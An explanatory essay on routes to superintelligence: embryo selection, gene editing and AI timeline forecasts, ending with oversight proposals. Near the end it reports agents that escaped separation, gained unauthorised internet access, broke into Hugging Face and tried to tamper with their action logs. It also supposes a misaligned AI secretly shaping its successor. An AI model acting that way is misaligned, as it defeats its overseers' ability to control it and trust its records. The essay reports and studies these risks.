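In September 2026, Nucleus Genomics launched a score that its founder said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14 points is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The best embryo would gain about 7 points over an average one.

Even this figure depends on how well the score predicts differences between siblings. A score can pick up the effects of growing up in a well-off family, but siblings share those effects, so that part of the score doesn't help in choosing between embryos. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore have to validate their scores within families.

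Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, tested a score built from published data on British twins. Among unrelated young adults, the score's correlation with general cognitive ability was 0.30. Between non-identical twins it was only 0.15. Siblings' IQs typically vary around their family's average by about 10.6 points, so choosing from ten embryos would gain:

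1.54 × 0.15 × 10.6 ≈ 2.4 points

Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19% of the variance between siblings, a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, the same calculation gives 7.1 points, so the company's arithmetic is consistent. In Shulman and Bostrom's formula, Nucleus's figure corresponds to capturing about 38% of the genetic variance, while the twin study implies less than 5%.

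*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post by the geneticist Sasha Gusev in The Infinitesimal, estimates a ceiling for scores of this type. It starts from a 2022 study of siblings, which suggested that even an ideal score could explain only 14% of the variance between them. Selecting among ten embryos would then add about 6 IQ points, less than the average difference of 8 points when the same person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart.

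| Estimate | Gain from choosing among 10 embryos |
|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' twin data, 2025 | About 2.4 points |
| Independent study in the journal *Cell*, 2019 | About 3 points |
| The Infinitesimal's ceiling | About 6 points |
| Nucleus's own estimate, 2026 | About 7 points |

Nucleus's estimate is above the ceiling partly because the company corrected for the unreliability of its test, a set of 13 verbal and numerical questions on which people's scores vary a good deal from one attempt to the next. Without the correction, the 19% would probably be nearer 12%. Correcting is reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than the result of one short test, but the estimate then depends on how unreliable the company assumes the test to be.

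The estimated ceiling may be too low. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's page *Sasha Gusev* mentions a preprint arguing that the 2022 study mishandled the siblings' DNA. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an older analysis on gwern.net, put the limit at 9 points. Lin and colleagues' result doesn't refute Nucleus's claim either, because the company used more data and a newer method. But Nucleus has an obvious interest in a high number, and the independent evidence supports a gain of only a few points.

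None of these scores can reliably identify the smartest embryo. If Nucleus's 19% is right, the higher-scoring of two siblings will be smarter about 64% of the time. With the twin study's correlation, the figure falls to 55%. The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended in September that Nucleus stop implying its service could accurately pick the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal.

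A small average gain can still matter at the top of the range. If a group's average IQ rises by 7 points, the share above 145 goes from about 0.14% to 0.57%. About 95,000 babies a year are born after IVF in the United States. If they all gained 7 points, roughly 400 more of them each year would have an IQ above 145, an increase of about 8% for the whole country. This might help science, but it wouldn't produce a superintelligence.

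### Many generations in a dish

Repeating the selection could produce much larger gains. In iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this fits several generations of selection into a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up.

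Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to 65 IQ points, and ten rounds up to 130. They thought each round might take six months or less, so ten rounds might take five years or less. If the genetic score used to choose embryos captured only a fifth of the genetic variance, the upper limits would fall to roughly 29 and 58 points, even if the score stayed as accurate in later rounds as in the first.

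The laboratory would also need more than one couple. If it started with a single couple, it would soon be crossing brothers with sisters, which brings harmful recessive mutations together and uses up the genetic variation that selection depends on. Starting with many couples would avoid this, but the eventual child would be only distantly related to each of them, so parents who wanted a child of their own might reasonably refuse.

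### Editing instead of selecting

Gene editing could introduce variants that neither parent has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each edit adds 0.2 IQ points. A hundred successful edits would add 20. But if only half of the chosen variants affect intelligence, the gain is 10. And if each edit has a 1% chance of causing serious damage, only about 37% of embryos would avoid it (0.99^100).

Bostrom also discussed "spell-checking" a genome. Everyone carries many rare mutations, some of them slightly harmful, and gene editing could replace them with the usual versions. This wouldn't require a score for intelligence, but researchers would still have to tell harmful mutations from harmless ones.

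Parts of both methods already work in animals or in human cells:

| Step | Animals | Human cells |
|---|---|---|
| Make eggs from stem cells | Produced fertile mice (2016) | Early precursors of eggs |
| Make sperm from stem cells | Produced mice, after the cells matured in a living testis (2011) | Early precursors of sperm |
| Repeat the full cycle of selection for intelligence | Not shown | Not shown |
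| Edit many copies of the same sequence | Pigs born with 25 viral sequences disabled (2017) | More than 13,000 sites in one cell (2020) |
| Make hundreds of different, chosen edits in an embryo | Not shown | Not shown |

Editing embryos for intelligence would be harder than the experiments that made record numbers of edits. The targets in each of those experiments were nearly identical, so one molecular guide could find them all, whereas each variant that affects intelligence would need its own. Editing can also damage embryos. In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University found that cutting DNA in human embryos often made them lose part or all of a chromosome. Newer editors that change single letters without cutting both strands reduce this danger but don't remove it.

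The main obstacle to repeated selection is making human eggs and sperm from other cells. Conception, a startup backed by Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into eggs, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first birth from eggs or sperm made this way in the mid-2030s, according to EA Forum.

### Would the predictions hold?

Researchers mostly don't know which genetic variants cause differences in intelligence. A genetic score may include a variant only because people tend to inherit it together with a nearby variant that has the real effect. This hardly matters for one round of embryo selection, since siblings inherit long stretches of DNA whole. Over many rounds, the neighbouring variants separate and the score becomes less accurate. With gene editing, changing the wrong variant would have no effect on intelligence.

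The scores also work less well outside the populations that supplied the data. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* reports that predictions are less accurate for people of non-European ancestry. Better data from other populations would reduce this problem but would take years to collect.

The Infinitesimal describes a study of cognitive ability in which variants that appeared to help the children who carried them tended to have the opposite association when only the parents carried them, with a correlation of −0.59. This might mean that a gain in one generation partly reverses in the next, but Gusev thinks it more likely that something is distorting the estimates. Either way, researchers don't yet understand the predictors well enough to rely on them for ten rounds of selection.

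Changing thousands of variants could also affect other traits, though the evidence within the normal range is fairly reassuring. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* compared people whose scores were three standard deviations above and below average, and found almost no meaningful differences in behaviour problems or body measurements. Prediction also remained linear, with no sign of a sudden loss of benefit at the highest scores.

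But iterated selection would go far beyond three standard deviations. Adding 130 points to an average person's IQ would raise it to 230, almost nine standard deviations above the mean. IQ compares people with one another, and there has never been anyone at that level to compare with. Breeders have already moved chickens well outside their original range. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised several strains on the same feed and found that at eight weeks the 2005 strain weighed more than four times as much as one from 1957. But fast-growing chickens also suffer more leg and heart problems. Selecting for intelligence might similarly cause problems such as epilepsy or mental illness, and doctors might discover this only as the children grew up.

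### Law and ethics

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that embryo screening with polygenic scores "should not be used clinically at this time". Britain allows embryo testing only for serious conditions, while the United States has no such limit. Rules on editing embryos for pregnancy are much stricter. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited it, though a few had possible exceptions. A Chinese court had already jailed the scientist He Jiankui for creating the first gene-edited babies.

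Critics compare selection for intelligence to eugenics. Defenders answer that twentieth-century eugenic programmes sterilised people by force, whereas parents who use selection choose it for themselves. This is a good reply to the charge of state coercion. It doesn't help parents who would rather not select but fear that their children will fall behind.

Cost is another objection. City News Service puts a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000, so the customers are mostly rich. Prices could fall, and governments could pay, as some already do for IVF. A gain of a few IQ points is smaller than many advantages that rich children already have. A gain of 60 points would matter much more, and if the rich got it first, the inequality could last for generations.

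A child can't consent to embryo selection or gene editing, though no child consents to the genes they get by chance either. Selecting another embryo means a different child is born, while a failed edit harms a child who might otherwise have been healthy and who could pass the damage on. The case for testing is therefore much stronger for editing, but a full test would follow the children, and perhaps their own children, for decades.

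In surveys, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, according to the EA Forum. Shulman and Bostrom noted that approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and then rose sharply. Attitudes to embryo testing might change in the same way if the first selected children turned out well.

### Why it takes so long

City News Service reports that there were several hundred children from commercial embryo screening in 2025, and that the oldest known are just over five. Nobody will know how well the screening predicted their intelligence until more of them are old enough for reliable tests. Even a brilliant child usually needs about two decades before contributing to research.

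Iterated selection would take longer. If the first birth from stem-cell eggs came in 2035 and a ten-round programme started at once, without safety trials, the resulting child would be born around 2041. That child would finish a doctorate in the late 2060s, assuming the usual age.

A commenter in *SRG 4* applied Good's argument about machines to people, suggesting that more intelligent people might find ways to produce people more intelligent than themselves. Each generation would take 20 years or more, compared with months for an AI model. Another commenter pointed out that even someone far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann wouldn't have time to master every field. A team of such people would be a more plausible superintelligence than any one of its members.

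Some enthusiasts want to shorten the wait by editing genes in adult brains. In 2023 researchers used a precise gene editor to change one site in the genome in up to 42% of cells in the mouse cortex. An adult treatment would have to change hundreds of sites across a whole human brain, and it would do little if the important variants act mainly while the brain is growing.

### Smarter people before smarter machines

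Bostrom called enhancing people first perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He argued in The Conversation that it would be better on balance if "a more competent breed of human" oversaw the transition, even if enhancement made it happen sooner. Smarter people might work out how to control a superintelligent machine, or see more clearly that they hadn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, has argued for stopping its development and using the time to make people smarter.

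The argument depends on intelligence improving safety research more than dangerous research. One participant in *SRG 4* objected that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas. The reading group's notes list the relationship between IQ and the ability to avoid catastrophic errors as a question that still needs study. Enhancement could make the world less safe if it raised technical ability without improving judgement, or if most of the enhanced researchers worked on making AI more powerful.

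Time is the more immediate difficulty. If the largest AI organisations meet their goal of matching human intelligence within ten years, a child conceived today will still be in primary school when they do. Enhancement, like brain emulation, could come first only if AI were delayed by several decades. A pause of five or ten years wouldn't be enough, except perhaps to test an adult treatment that doesn't yet exist.

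Supporters can answer that nobody knows how long AI will take, and that research on eggs, sperm and safer gene editing would help treat infertility and disease anyway. These are reasonable arguments for funding the research now, in case AI takes a long time. They are much weaker arguments for counting on enhanced people to manage AI if it keeps progressing at its present pace.

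## How much warning would each route give?

People have been predicting when superintelligence will arrive for more than 60 years. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He had no trend to extrapolate and relied on a theory of how groups of neurons work together. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural networks. Nobody built one before the century ended, but his guess about neural networks looks sound today.

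Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also expected machines to take over more and more skilled work beforehand. They have been doing so for decades, so this gives little idea of how close superintelligence is.

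In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated computing power per dollar to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045, when a single year's new machines would be a billion times as powerful as all human minds. He expected the software to come largely from detailed brain scans, but today's leading models learned mostly from text. Many experts used to consider 2029 far too early, but some specialists now expect human-level AI even sooner. Vinge and Kurzweil may both be roughly right about the date, but they couldn't predict from hardware trends what people would notice first.

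### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the years beforehand

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in a 2018 blog post that the approach to superintelligence would be hard to miss. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one that is already extremely valuable. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* gives Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that the world economy must double over four years before it first doubles within one year.

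World output now grows by about 3% a year. To double it in four years, growth could rise from 3% to 10%, 25% and then 42%:

1.03 × 1.10 × 1.25 × 1.42 ≈ 2

The first of those years would look normal. If output then doubled in the fifth year, people would have had about three years of unusual growth as warning. Even Christiano's slow takeoff could therefore be very fast by government standards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that economic figures might give no warning, because laws and habits could keep AI out of much of the economy until it was already dangerous. He expected the sharp change to come when AI could do AI research itself and, like Byrnes, cited human evolution as a precedent.

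The two men did find one event on which their predictions differed. Yudkowsky gave AI more than a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky only slightly, since both had thought a gold unlikely and the result is weak evidence about how takeoff would go.

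By September 2026 Christiano was much more worried about the near future. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he said there was now a meaningful risk of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term". He thought full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years. Within six months of full automation, algorithms might improve more than they have since the transformer was introduced, which he believed would result in superintelligence. He estimated the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs.

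Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. His new statement doesn't necessarily contradict that view, because his 2018 argument was about the years before AI could do all the research, and gradual progress can still end in six very fast months. But the world economy has not yet had the growth his test requires. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 without that growth, Yudkowsky would have been right about the economic warning.

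Christiano's November predictions were more alarming. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he said AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

### Why the forecasts differ by decades

Informed forecasts of superintelligence can change within months. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding and reaches superintelligence in 2027, though the group presented this as only one possibility. By December it had moved its typical dates to May 2031 for an AI that could replace software engineers and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The new model allowed for shortages of power, data centres and chips. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, told The Guardian that many people had moved their forecasts to later dates because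 AI's performance was so uneven, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*.

The forecast dates then became earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In November, the group brought its dates forward again because METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

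They reached this date by several methods:

- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

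The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most rely on data from one company. METR thought the true change in pace could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Even in the most aggressive version of the August model by Lifland and colleagues, the acceleration that METR's figures imply had less than a 4% chance. They are still trying to work out why the model was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about its new dates. Thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

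A test called TasteVal provides some separate evidence about research taste. It compares AI with 24 human experts on eight AI development tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave TasteVal as one of his reasons for saying that full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). But the test covers only designing experiments and interpreting the results, so it doesn't show whether AI can choose the right problem.

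Chan and colleagues cite a simpler extrapolation from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete half the time. It suggests that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. If that length was eight hours at the start of 2026 and doubles every three months, it reaches about four working years by mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, as it did earlier, it reaches only about four working weeks. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) add that nobody knows what length of task would show that AI could replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite length would.

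Other groups give much later dates. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May, and their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
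| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can replace all of a company's AI researchers | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI can complete research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI passes a set of tests that includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |
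| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert) |

Different definitions account for part of the gap. An AI could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still fail Metaculus's test because it couldn't control a robot well enough. The Institute's definition depends on whichever occupation takes longest. If AI surpassed professionals in 99 of 100 occupations by 2030 but needed until 2050 for the last, the right answer would be 2050. At the other extreme, Sam Altman and Elon Musk say the singularity has already begun, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Axios uses "singularity" to mean the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development.

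The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues leave out any large deliberate slowdown, whereas an ordinary forecast has to allow for laws, wars and pauses. The Metaculus and Institute figures date from before METR's report, and the Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But wording and timing can't fully explain a gap of more than 20 years. Many experts evidently doubt that recent trends in AI research will carry over to the rest of the economy.

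### Early signs on each route

The times in this table are rough, and for the slower routes they assume that people continue to do most of the research.

| Route | Slowest step | Earliest public sign | Likely time from sign to superintelligence | Who would see it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that improves AI | Experiments and training runs | A lasting rise in the pace of AI progress | Months to several years | Staff at the leading AI companies |
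| Scaling today's networks | Building data centres and chip factories | Large orders for chips and power | Several years, if scale is enough | Chip makers, power companies and investors |
| A brain-inspired algorithm | Finding the idea | A system that learns new skills from very little experience | Weeks to years | The team that finds it |
| Whole brain emulation | Scanning a human brain | A convincing emulation of a mouse | More than ten years | Microscopy laboratories and their funders |
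| Brain-computer interfaces | Surgery and medical trials | An implant that makes healthy people think better | Decades, unless AI does most of the thinking | Doctors and regulators |
| Repeated embryo selection | Waiting for children to grow up | The first birth from eggs made in a laboratory | More than 30 years | Fertility clinics |

If METR is right about Anthropic, the warning sign for AI that improves AI has already appeared. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, according to Infobae. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

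The shortest time for a brain-inspired algorithm assumes that Byrnes is right about a sudden breakthrough.

### Why AI research is easier to hide

A company can use a new model for research months before outsiders know it exists. METR's findings depended on three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained since the summer. The Indian Express reports that the first finished training in July, and METR published its report on 5 November, so outsiders learned about that model at least three months late. Three months bring six months' worth of progress at twice the old pace, and would bring two and a half years' worth at ten times that pace.

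The public estimates rose as newer models became known. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, about six weeks before METR reported 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its usual rate.

Outsiders who can see the evidence may still be unable to share it. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of what could slow the company's research, which a forecaster would need. A company may also misread its own evidence. In May, METR found that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion.

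Implants and embryo selection are much harder to advance in secret. Each implant requires a surgeon and a volunteer, and a company that wants to sell the device has to show regulators the results. A clinic could create embryos in secret, but the children would need time to grow up. A programme that began today would have no adult researchers until the late 2040s, whereas a company with a new AI model can start thousands of copies within hours.

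### How one route could set off another

Progress on a fast route could shorten the warning on a slow one. AI has already sped up connectomics by taking over most of the proofreading, so imaging is now the harder part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emulation project needs 12 years of analysis and 8 years of scanning. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the project takes just over 9 years instead of 20. AI could also shorten the scanning by improving the microscopes, but someone would still have to build and run them.

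A better map of the brain could speed up AI if it revealed a learning rule that engineers could use. Automated researchers might also find such a rule by themselves. In that case, the brain-inspired breakthrough would probably happen inside a large AI company with plenty of computers ready to run it.

Chan and colleagues also mention that AI could speed up the development of robotics needed to automate chip factories and, more speculatively, help develop brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster. People with such interfaces might supervise AI better, but surgery and trials would still limit their number.

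People with enhanced intelligence could speed up AI research, but the first of them would be unlikely to contribute before the middle of the century. AI is therefore much more likely to trigger progress on the biological routes than the reverse. If AI reached superintelligence first, it might develop emulation and enhancement far ahead of their present timetables.

### Less time to keep control

Testing takes time even when a company cooperates. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. If progress were ten times faster, 11 weeks would bring about two years' worth of advances at the old pace, so METR's report would describe models Anthropic had long since replaced.

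Chan and colleagues argue that defences would fall further behind in some fields than in others. In computer security, AI can help attackers and defenders at similar speed. Defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

Human oversight could also weaken just as it became more important. If people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned AI could also secretly shape its successor to share its goals. Chan and colleagues describe a recent case in which OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.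 They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident involved no superintelligence, but it shows that current safeguards can fail even when a company means to keep its agents apart.

Power could end up with whoever was ahead when progress accelerated. A three-month lead matters little at today's pace, but if everyone's progress became ten times faster, it would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A country might turn such a lead into military superiority, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first or threaten to. Inside a country, a small group with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key officials or evade the usual checks on its power. Theft could also erase the lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

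Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the effects could be milder. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it became superhuman in general. Even a generally superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research, and if its abilities spread quickly to many companies and countries, no single leader could dominate. These are good reasons to expect daily life to change later than the laboratories do. They are less reassuring about control of the AI, because a company could lose control of its model before the model had any visible effect on the economy.

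To get more warning, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard information to officials and outside auditors:

- how much of the research AI does and how fast algorithms are improving, so that people can detect an acceleration when it starts;
- how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers, and what slows them down, so that analysts can make better estimates of r;
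- how companies supervise AI inside their own laboratories, how they decide to use it more widely, and what has gone wrong.

Existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use only for their own research or don't specify which figures companies must report. Governments could also require independent tests before a company starts using a new model internally, or station inspectors at the company, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose AI is best at AI research.

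Reporting is useful only if someone can act on it. The same proposals therefore include limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. Governments would have to agree on these measures in advance, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once progress accelerated. A government could also misuse these powers to slow down every company except one it favoured.
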